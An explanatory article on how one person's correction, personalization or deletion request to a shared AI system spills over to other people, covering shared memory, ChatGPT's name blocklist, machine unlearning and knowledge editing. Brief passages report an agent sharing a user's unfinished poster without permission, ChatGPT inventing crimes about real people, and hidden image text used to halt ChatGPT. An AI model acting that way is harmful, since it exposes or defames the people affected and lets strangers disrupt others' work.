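# How one person's change request alters what a shared AI system does for others

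## Why a change for one user can reach others

Many AI systems serve large numbers of people, and a change that one of them asks for can alter what the system does for the others. For example, a clinical team might share an assistant that answers questions about patient records. An analyst asks it to count last year's patients and explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The assistant answers 2, which is right for her, and stores the exchange. Later, a colleague asks for last year's count and means the calendar year, for which the right answer is 0. The assistant reuses the analyst's meaning and answers 2 again, and nothing on the screen shows the colleague why. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a kind of failure that needs no attacker, since the analyst's instruction was sensible and the assistant simply kept applying it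 after she had left.

The analyst made a change request, which is a demand that a system correct, personalize or delete something for the person or body that makes it. She is the requester. Her colleague is a third party, someone who did not make the request but whom the system may treat differently as a result. Third parties can include people who don't use the system. In a review of 58 studies, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use the same assistant from "non-users", whom it affects only through information about them or through outputs that reach them. A loan applicant whom a bank's model scores is also a non-user in this sense.

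The spillover is the difference between what a third party gets if the request is honored and what they would have got otherwise. It can be beneficial. For example, if one user reports that a museum's opening hours are wrong and the provider corrects them, everyone who asks afterwards is better off.

A correction request concerns something false in the system's outputs. A personalization request, such as the analyst's about the meaning of "last year", concerns how the requester wants the system to serve them. A deletion request demands that the system stop using certain data. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a real deletion request, an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. The email told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers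 had trained thousands of models on the collection.

A provider that wants to honor a request can usually make the change in several places, and who else is affected depends largely on which one it chooses. Two requests of the same kind can therefore differ in how many people they affect.

### Where a change can land

Some of these places make sense only with a rough idea of how a model is made. A model is a very large formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula, billions of them in a modern chatbot. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an existing model with a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own support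 conversations. After training, no weight belongs to one customer or one fact. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses to policymakers who picture a model as a database that nobody can find a person's row in the weights and delete it.

The shallowest change is an output filter, a separate piece of software that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks some of them. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. A filter on a phrase affects everyone whose answer would have contained that phrase, including people with a good reason to ask, while other users notice nothing. Some filters are themselves trained models that make errors, as Bogen and colleagues note, so it can be hard to tell exactly who will be affected. A provider could turn on the filter for the requester's account alone, but that would do little for a man who wants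 a chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood about him, because the purpose of such a request is to change what other people see.

The analyst's definition went into shared state, meaning stored notes, conversations or code that an assistant reuses across its users. It reaches only people who draw on the same store and whose questions cause the system to retrieve it. *Working with Agentic \`Teammates'* (2026), a study of an AI agent in workplace chat, quotes a participant who did not want what the agent learned in a space of 20 people to turn up in a space of 1,500. The developers had already separated one-to-one conversations from the group space, and some participants found the agent less useful as a result. Users can also assume a separation that does not exist. Chen and colleagues describe two people who ran the same application in separate sessions that shared a cache (a store of recent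 results), which did not distinguish between them. A preference should not reach anyone else if it is stored in a profile that only the requester's own sessions can read.

A provider can also change the model's weights, by fine-tuning or by editing them directly. Everyone's questions run through the same weights, so a change could affect any user and anyone the model makes predictions about. The answer to any given question may well stay the same, but nobody can tell in advance which answers will change. Only three of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed concern people connected through common infrastructure such as a model, a cache or a memory layer, compared with 32 on people who use the same assistant. This is partly because the review excluded work purely on model training.

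Lastly, the provider can remove or alter the training examples and train a new model on the resulting data. This affects everyone who uses the new model or is judged by it, and the change carries over to later models trained on the same data. Removing the examples without retraining has much less effect. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence on existing models, and that future models may inherit that influence if the provider builds them from the old ones.

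### Measuring a spillover

The basic measurement is a paired run. Put the third party's question to the system without the change, put the same question to the system with the change, hold everything else fixed, and compare. Yang and colleagues write this down for shared state. Let S be the stored state before the requester's exchange, S⁺ the state after the system has saved it, and x the third party's question. If f stands for the assistant, the comparison is between

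f(x, S) and f(x, S⁺).

In one set-up, the two memories held four and five records, so they differed by only one stored exchange. The researchers also minimized the randomness in the assistant's word choice and repeated each run three times.

The effect of a filter or a record in a shared store is easy to test by switching off the filter or removing the record and asking again. A change to the weights is harder to test because the model without the change may not exist until somebody trains it. Training twice on identical data can also give two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Comparing one model trained with a record to one trained without it therefore mixes the effect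 of the record with random differences between the two training runs.

Luck in training can considerably affect a model's results. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models differing only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. With the original seed, enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had appeared to produce a statistically significant improvement, but it vanished under new seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the results of three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights, identical except for the seed, varied by more than the effect of any change in data or method that the researchers tried. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, and it did not affect every measure, since all three models kept reasoning in Greek,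 as intended.

Suppose a lender deletes some records and retrains its model, and the new model rejects an applicant whom the old one accepted. She cannot conclude that the deletion caused the rejection, because retraining on the full data might also have led to it. To find out, the lender would have to train many models with the records and many without, then compare the two sets of outputs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the change after a deletion is larger than training randomness alone would produce.

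Comparing averages is not enough for that test. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always shifts accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and another whose removal shifts it by 1 point, but only one time in ten. The average shift is the same, but a small certain change and a rare large one affect users differently. In a small artificial task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a case where removing one example moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Measuring these effects by brute force can take hundreds of training runs, so both groups work on ways to estimate them with less computation.

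If the lender retrained only because somebody asked for a deletion, the applicant's refusal would not have happened without that request, even if it came from random variation in training. Comparing the old model with the new one shows the change she actually experienced. Showing that the deleted data made the difference requires comparing repeated retrainings with and without those records, to isolate what they contributed.

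### What exact unlearning guarantees

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. Since training is random, "no longer influence" cannot mean that the result matches one particular model. Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition that copes with this, and Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, still use it. Unlearning is exact if its result is distributed as if the model had been trained without the deleted data. Write D for the training data, x for the record to remove, A for the training procedure and R for the unlearning procedure. Then R is exact if, for every D and every x in it,

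R(D, A(D), x) =ᵈ A(D without x),

where =ᵈ means "has the same probability distribution as". On the left, someone trains on everything and then unlearns x. On the right, x was never there. Retraining from scratch satisfies the condition trivially, and the research problem is to find something cheaper that also does. Neel and colleagues work with an approximate version, in which the probability of any set of published models may differ between the two sides, but only by a fixed factor plus a small constant.

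Bogen and colleagues avoid the word "exact" because it overstates what unlearning achieves. A model that has exactly unlearned someone's phone number may still produce it from patterns in the other phone numbers.

The definition compares the new model with one trained without x, not with the model people were using before the deletion, so it doesn't require other users' answers to stay the same. Suppose a simple model estimates the rent on a street as the average of four known rents: 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 2,000. Every user gets an estimate of 1,250. If the tenant who pays 2,000 withdraws her record, every user then gets 1,000. The deletion fully meets the definition, yet every other user's estimate falls by a fifth because her record had been raising it. A procedure that removed her record but kept the estimate at 1,250 would fail the definition.

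With thousands of rents on file, withdrawing one would have little effect, because an average over many records barely changes when one is removed. Ginart and colleagues rely on this in one of their two fast deletion methods for clustering, which sorts data into groups around average points. Large effects are more likely when many similar records are removed together. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) retrained a model without half of the right-wing men among the fictitious people in its training data. A standard measure of group bias, taken on people outside that data, rose from 4.25 to 30.42.

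Deletion requests can affect other people's privacy as well as a model's accuracy or bias. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a man named Bob who tests a model before its release, finds that it does not repeat his personal information, and so does not request deletion. Other people do, and the company processes their requests together. The final model it publishes does repeat Bob's information, and he can no longer object. An experiment by Carlini and colleagues, which Cianfarani and Cohen cite, gives this mechanism some support. After the researchers removed the training records that were easiest to detect from a model's behavior, other records became easier to detect.

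In practice, deleting one person's data can therefore change a model's outputs for other people for two reasons. Some of the change comes from the absence of the data and would occur even with exact unlearning. The rest is damage caused by an inexact unlearning method. Telling them apart requires comparing the original model, the model after unlearning, and a model retrained without the data. Better engineering can reduce the damage, but the change caused by the data's absence is inherent to deletion.

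### A change, a worse result, and a wrong

The paired run shows only that the output changed, not that it got worse or that anyone was wronged.

Whether the new output is worse has to be judged from the third party's side. Yang and colleagues count a transfer between users as harmful only if the change traces back to the stored exchange and spoils the later user's task; they do not aim to stop all transfer. When their assistant adds an "Action item" line to one user's summary because another user liked it, many readers would not mind. "Worse" can also mean either less accurate or less favorable. If the rent of 2,000 was a typing error, the new estimate is more accurate, but a landlord who hoped to charge 1,250 still loses by it. Similarly, an applicant whom a model used to accept by mistake loses when the mistake is corrected.

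A change wrongs a third party only if somebody owed them better treatment than they got. The colleague with the false patient count has a fair case, since the assistant was supposed to answer her question but answered the analyst's instead. The landlord's case looks much weaker, because his higher estimate depended on a record that a stranger was free to withdraw, and it is hard to see why he had any claim to it. Whether someone was wronged therefore depends heavily on the baseline, the state of affairs used to measure a gain or loss. The system's earlier output is a convenient baseline for measurement, but nobody was necessarily entitled to it.

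People can also be wronged even when no output gets worse. In *Working with Agentic \`Teammates'*, the agent found a participant's unfinished poster in a team folder and shared it with the team without permission. The participant had not wanted anyone to see it yet, though the colleagues may have been glad to.

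## Correction by blocking: the names ChatGPT would not say

In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was naming him among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, an entity of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who had flagged the bribes (Fortune, 2023). He was never charged.

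Hood threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, 28 days to respond. The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). But by mid-2023, ChatGPT was breaking off at the name "Brian Hood" even when the conversation had nothing to do with bribery. OpenAI had apparently met Hood's correction request with an output filter for every ChatGPT user.

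The practice became widely known only in late November 2024, when users noticed that "David Mayer" had the same effect. ChatGPT would begin to answer a question such as "Who is David Mayer?", then delete its text, show an error message and end the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* added the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Other users found that the same thing happened with David Faber, a television news anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer.

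Within days ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again. When Entrepreneur asked about him, the chatbot replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more detail, a sensible way to handle a common name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still triggered the error.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what reporters inferred

The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports two statements from OpenAI. The company first said only that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name. It did not explain what triggered the tool, and it declined to discuss the other names.

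Reporters supplied the rest of the explanation, on uneven evidence. The evidence is strongest for Hood, who threatened legal action and reached an agreement about filtering, after which ChatGPT would not say his name. Turley had complained publicly in April 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, but he told 404 Media that he had not filed a lawsuit and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza had posted advice on using European data protection law to make OpenAI delete a person's data, and Techdirt inferred in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that OpenAI answered his deletion request by blocking his name. Nobody had a good explanation for Faber. Zittrain said he had not asked for anything, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*.

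Many people online guessed that "David Mayer" was David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. He denied having made a request, and ChatGPT could write "David de Rothschild" normally. Two other checks weaken the theory that lawsuits against OpenAI explain the list. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, a radio host who had actually sued OpenAI for defamation, and his name caused no error. 404 Media noticed that The New York Times had cited both professors' work in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but the names of other writers cited there worked normally.

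Ars Technica said in its headline that it would explain why the names were blocked, but Techdirt objected that the article offered the same speculation as everyone else's. The reporter, Benj Edwards, replied that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed them. OpenAI's silence was weak evidence, but Edwards was largely right about the mechanism, since OpenAI has now described such a filter to Canadian regulators. The reason for blocking five of the six names is still a guess.

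### How the filter works

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (May 2026) describes the procedure. OpenAI adds the person's verified information, such as a name, to a blocklist. One filter checks the user's prompt against the list, and another checks ChatGPT's answer. If either finds a match, the user does not get the answer.

The behavior in 2024 fits this description. 404 Media reported that the error occurred even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain the forbidden name, so something must have detected it in the output or while the output was being generated. The vanishing text also suggests that other software removed an answer the model had already produced.

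The best evidence that the block lay outside the model is that it affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, as Willison (2024) notes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*. It did not affect OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own products on its models. Anyone could therefore make a rough version of the paired run from the previous section by entering the same name in both. This also meant that if the model still tended to connect Hood with a bribery conviction, a product built on the API could repeat the falsehood to its users.

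A filter that matches only a name affects everyone who has that name, so blocking a false story about one Brian Hood also blocks a wedding speech for another.

### Who bore the cost

Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or thousands of people may share the name David Mayer. While the block lasted, they could not get help with a CV or letter that contained their name. The block also affected people with other names. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have ChatGPT sort the class list, and a request to summarize a web page could fail because the name appeared somewhere on the page.

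The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's work. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, added "David Mayer" in faint type to an image of a math equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who missed the faint text would not have known why. A website owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

The filter also blocked true information, so someone researching the Australian bribery case could no longer learn from ChatGPT that Hood had helped to expose it. Such a filter can harm even the person it is supposed to protect. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased".

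Blocking Hood's name also had benefits, some of them for third parties. ChatGPT no longer led readers to believe that Hood was a criminal, and other men called Brian Hood no longer risked having an employer or a neighbor attach the bribery story to them. Such mix-ups can be dangerous. David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had his name used as an alias by a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list. His family said that he had suffered frozen payments and disrupted travel as a result. OpenAI would not say whether ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" was connected to him.

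### Forty people with one name

A provider can choose a narrower filter, but a narrower filter protects the requester less reliably. Suppose 40 people are called Anna Berg. One of them, a dentist, discovers that a chatbot falsely describes her as a convicted fraudster, and she asks the provider for a block. Two of the others are also dentists, and another, an accountant, does have a fraud conviction.

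| What the filter matches | Who may still be misdescribed | Whom the chatbot can no longer discuss |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Nobody | All 40, of whom 39 made no request |
| The name plus "dentist" | The requester, when an answer leaves out her occupation or calls her a dental surgeon | The three dentists, of whom two made no request |
| The name plus the fraud claim | The requester, when an answer words the claim unexpectedly or contains a new falsehood | The accountant, on the subject of her real conviction |

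If users ask about all 40 people with the name equally often, and one in five answers about the requester contains the false claim, a filter on the name blocks 195 answers about other people (39 × 5) for every false answer it prevents. Filtering on both name and occupation reduces that to 10, provided that every answer mentions the person's occupation. If some answers don't, the filter misses false claims about the requester, and readers could think they are about any of the 40.

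The filter on the false claim is probably best for the namesakes in most cases, but it is also the hardest to build. A crude version that matched Hood's name together with "bribery" would have blocked the true story along with the false one, since both are about bribes. Distinguishing a man who took bribes from a man who reported them requires a trained model to interpret the sentence, and the model will sometimes get it wrong. Even a perfect filter on one false claim would miss falsehoods that nobody has discovered yet, which a filter on the name would stop.

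### Why a provider blocks instead of correcting

Techdirt's explanation is that hard-coding a few names may be the cheapest way to get rid of nuisance legal threats. That is plausible, but there are also technical reasons. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when it has confirmed an inaccuracy, it may try to fine-tune the model, and that it blocks the information if fine-tuning doesn't work. The regulators accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a model will never repeat a particular falsehood, because there is no database of facts to correct.

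Correcting the training data is no easier. When ChatGPT falsely accused Turley, it cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, so there was no article to correct. Even where a source exists, finding it can be hard. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who asked OpenAI for all the data about them in its training sets. OpenAI replied that it had no index of individuals. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but this would not turn up every passage about the person. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs, but this does not change the models already in use.

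A block avoids these difficulties. The provider can add it quickly, it catches every version of the false story that contains the name, and removing it restores the old behavior, as happened with David Mayer. Editing the fact in the weights would leave people free to talk about Hood, but it has side effects, which the next section covers.

### Does hiding a falsehood correct it?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand that false data about them be corrected, not just withheld. Article 16 grants this right to rectification, which is separate from the right to erasure. Article 5(1)(d) also requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.

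The Austrian nonprofit noyb has used these provisions in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who told Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date, saying it couldn't. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

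The second complaint concerns a far more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, which noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces, he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. The crimes were invented, but the answer correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

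By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story. OpenAI had added web search, and the chatbot now looked people up when users asked about them. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because the false data may still be inside the system and the GDPR applies to internal data just as much as to data that users see.

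The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the model stores a false record. The real details in Holmen's story suggest that the model had learned something about him, but they don't show that it had stored the murders. It may have made them up while answering, in which case there was no false entry to rectify, only a tendency to produce false answers. That tendency can still return when somebody uses the model without the filter or web search that hides it, so noyb's worry doesn't depend on a stored record. A good filter might satisfy the duty of accuracy if the duty covers only what users see, but OpenAI has to change the weights if it also covers what the model would produce without the filter.

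European regulators have not settled this. Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction over the Schrems complaint. The complaint then went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European establishment. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. Ireland also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending in early 2026.

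In November 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, which Chiara (2025) says included a breach of the accuracy principle. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, and no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

### Names and filters in 2026

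The Canadian findings of May 2026 concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired, but the regulators also considered the company's newer measures. OpenAI still describes blocklists as one of its tools. It is uncertain whether Hood or Turley is still on one, because the press tests date from December 2024 and OpenAI does not comment on individual cases.

OpenAI can now block a specific detail about a public figure while ChatGPT continues to give accurate information about them, much like the third filter in the Anna Berg example. In 2024, OpenAI told Schrems that it could not do something like this. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes the measure only for public figures, so a private person like the dentist may still have to choose between a block on her whole name and no block at all.

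She may not get that choice, because OpenAI acts on a correction request only if it can verify that the information relates to the requester, and a common name can make this impossible. OpenAI says it considers namesakes case by case when it assesses a request, but the findings give no rule for how. This caution protects the other 39 from having their name blocked, but it can leave the dentist with no remedy for a false claim that she was convicted. The regulators called these unverifiable requests a gap, and OpenAI gave them no figures on how common such requests are.

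OpenAI's other new measure pushes the model toward a web search when somebody asks about a person who has requested a correction. The answer can then draw on current pages and link to them so that the user can check it. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this helps. When GPT-5 Thinking, a model from 2025, wrote short biographies, its hallucination rate was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. The federal commissioner accepted the search measure, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, as an adequate way to correct ChatGPT's statements about people.

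A search affects namesakes much less than a block on the name does, because ChatGPT can still discuss all of them. But if the prompt contains only a name, the search could bring up whichever Anna Berg is most prominent online, or private details about one who made no request. The Canadian investigators saw a hint of the second problem in their tests of the older models, where GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 did without it.

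## Correction inside the model: editing one fact and changing others

Instead of blocking Brian Hood's name, OpenAI could in principle have changed the model itself so that it described him as the man who reported the bribes. Researchers call this knowledge editing. It makes a targeted change to the model's weights to replace one fact, and is meant to leave the rest alone. This takes far less computation than training a new model. But the model also uses the edited weights to answer questions about other people, so the edit can change those answers too.

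### How an edit works

Much of the later work builds on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They had GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, complete 1,000 sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right ending is "Seattle". Then they scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right ending from 27.0% to 8.5%. Next they restored the original numbers at one point in the calculation at a time. Restoring the best single point at the end of the subject's name raised the average probability to 19.5%. The most effective points were in the middle layers, where layers are the successive stages through which a model processes text.

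Meng and colleagues concluded that a component in these layers works like a lookup table. It represents the subject as a list of numbers, the key k. A weight matrix, W, turns the key into a second list, the value Wk, which carries what the model has learned about the subject.

To edit a fact, ROME first computes the subject's key, k*, by averaging over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a new value, v*, that makes the model give the desired answer (say, Paris for the Space Needle) while still treating the subject as the same kind of thing. The last step changes W so that k* retrieves v*:

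Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v* − Wk* is the change needed in the subject's value. C is the covariance of the keys, which measures how strongly their components occur together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The method is called "rank-one" because the matrix it adds to W is a single column multiplied by a single row.

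### Why other subjects change too

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, as intended. But the model multiplies every other subject's key by the same matrix. For another key k, the formula gives

Ŵk − Wk = s(v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The second subject's value therefore moves in the same direction as the first one's, by a share s that depends on how much the two keys overlap. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so the overlap is an ordinary dot product, and the keys are the unit vectors k* = (1, 0) and k = (0.8, 0.6). Then s = 0.8, and the second subject receives 80% of the change meant for the first. A subject with the key (0, 1) would receive none.

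The covariance term is meant to reduce this interference. If the two components tend to be large together in the stored keys, so that C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the share falls from 80% to 50%. The formula makes the edit depend less on patterns common to many keys, but editing one subject still affects the other unless their weighted overlap is zero.

Even with a share of 80%, the original answer may remain the most likely one, because later layers process the shifted value further. The share is therefore not the probability of a wrong answer. Still, overlap seems to predict which facts an edit disturbs. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly a model represents two facts before any edit, then edited one and recorded how far the output for the other moved. Across five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between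 similarity and movement was about 0.7 to 0.9. The true relationship may be weaker, because the researchers chose pairs to cover the full range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation, and their layer-by-layer analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3.

The overlaps often connect facts about people who have little to do with each other. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the fact that Kate Winslet is a UK citizen was highly similar to 1,257 of the other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one cluster of closely connected facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects.

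### Wanted and unwanted spillover

Some spillover is part of a proper correction. If a model wrongly gives a French sculptor's birthplace as Montreal, and her nationality as Canadian for that reason, correcting the birthplace should also correct the nationality. A correction can also rightly change facts about other people. In an example from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), adding the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also add the fact that Lily-Rose Depp has a brother. But correcting one sculptor's birthplace should not make an unrelated sculptor French. A second change is proper if it follows from the first, and the overlap between two keys does not measure that.

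Cohen and colleagues built a set of tests around this distinction. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| What the test asks about | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Carminowe's siblings | Prince joins them |
| The professions of Prince's siblings | Carminowe's profession joins them |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | Carminowe joins them |
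| The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name | Carminowe joins them |
| Prince's other siblings | Tyka Nelson is still one |
| Prince's mother | No change |

The researchers used 2,000 recent real facts and 2,000 invented ones. They counted only edits that had worked and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Editing methods that change the weights averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Edits carried over well to a subject's other names, but most of their consequences did not follow reliably. On GPT-2, ROME passed 27% of the tests of logical consequences, such as the one about Carminowe's siblings, and 38% of the tests of facts that should have stayed the same, such as Prince's mother.

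One reason is that the model stores a fact in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. The second sentence starts with a different subject, so it has a different key. An edit can therefore fail to change a fact that logically depends on it, yet change another only because its key is similar.

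Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, gave after ROME edits. The model had kept its old answer in about a fifth of them, so most of the failures were not cases where the edit changed too little. In 45% the model avoided answering, for example by calling the matter unknown, and in the rest it named something wrong or produced unrelated text.

### What happens to strangers

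To test whether editing one fact changes others, Meng and colleagues inserted false facts into a model and asked about neighbors, meaning other subjects for whom the old answer was true. For example, after the edit "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", they asked about Robert Millikan, another physicist. With two rival methods, the edited model placed Millikan in medicine too, but with ROME it did not. Before editing, GPT-2 XL rated the true answer more likely than the inserted one on 78% of neighbor questions. Across 7,500 edits, that share fell to 75% with ROME and to 40% with ordinary fine-tuning.

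That made ROME look fairly safe for third parties, but the average could hide differences between groups. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, looked for such differences using 3,516 edits to biographical facts. For instance, after editing the model to change one man's native language from Dutch to English, they checked whether it was still as confident that Barack Obama's native language is English. They compared the results by race, region and gender.

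One of their methods, MEND, trains a second network to compute the change in weights. When MEND edited a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people in African countries and East Asian people in Asian countries. Its confidence about citizens of North American countries was less affected. The researchers also tested MEMIT, which extends ROME to make many edits at once, on five models. The worst affected, a version of Mistral, lost confidence in 10 of 30 combinations of racial group and property, 9 of 35 for geographic origin and 3 of 8 for gender. Most combinations showed no loss even in that model, and a drop in confidence does not necessarily change the model's answer.

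The overlap formula does not fully explain these drops, because if part of a change from Dutch to English reached Obama, it should make English more likely for him. The drops may occur because a shift computed for one person has a less predictable effect when the model adds it to another person's value.

Editing a fact about a person can also make the model's other output about that person worse. When Halevy and colleagues changed people's recorded gender in GPT-J, its accuracy about the same people's field of work fell from 24% to 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. Three raters compared 252 pairs of texts from before and after MEMIT edits and found significantly more sexism after gender edits, most of which went from male to female. In one text, the edited model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". A transgender woman who asks a provider to correct her gender would be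 requesting this kind of edit.

Simple tests can miss such side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model after ROME edits to facts about places such as Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the USSR in response to unrelated questions, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change.

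### Recent models and fine-tuning

The models in these early experiments are now several generations old, but editing one fact can change others in newer models too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 31 billion weights on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. For each false fact they used 150 training questions, and they added 500 on other topics to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They then tested facts up to five links away in a network of 432,562 facts, where two facts are linked if they mention the same person, place or thing.

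In about 139,000 checks of facts the models had known before an edit, roughly 36% of the answers became wrong after it. Errors still appeared five links away from the edited fact. The smallest model was least affected. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that ROME did better on larger models, though they measured a mixture of wanted and unwanted changes.

Facts with popular answers were the most vulnerable. An answer is popular here if many other facts also have it as their answer. A third party therefore need not be famous to be at risk. For example, an obscure violinist's birthplace has a popular answer if she was born in London.

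When the edited subject and the other subject had almost identical names, the error rate was 64%, which puts a requester's namesakes at risk. But such pairs made up less than 1% of the total. Among facts at the same distance from the same edit, name similarity did not predict which ones would go wrong.

These rates probably overstate the errors a careful provider would cause. The training strongly reinforced a falsehood, whereas a real correction adds a truth that may fit better with what the model has already learned. The researchers also required answers to match an accepted name exactly, so they may have counted some correct but differently worded answers as errors. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. After a batch of 100 updates, one Gemma model got wrong 77% of the questions it had previously answered correctly on one benchmark, and 9% on another.

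Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing the model during training if its answers to a few popular questions changed. On one Qwen model, this lowered the average error rate on neighboring facts from 80% to 68%, so the model still got most of them wrong.

### Thousands of edits

If a provider edited its model for every valid request, the side effects of those edits would accumulate. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to prevent this by protecting a chosen set of keys. It restricts each edit to directions in which those keys have no component, so the edit doesn't change what those keys retrieve.

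In the two-number example, suppose AlphaEdit protects k = (0.8, 0.6). The edit can then respond only to the perpendicular direction, (0.6, −0.8). The first subject can still receive its full change, and the protected one receives none. But an unprotected third subject whose key is (0.6, −0.8) would receive 167% of the change, up from 60% under the original edit, because the edit has to be stronger to work through the only direction left. Real keys have thousands of components, which leaves many more directions for the edit to use, but the protection still covers only the subjects that somebody thought to include.

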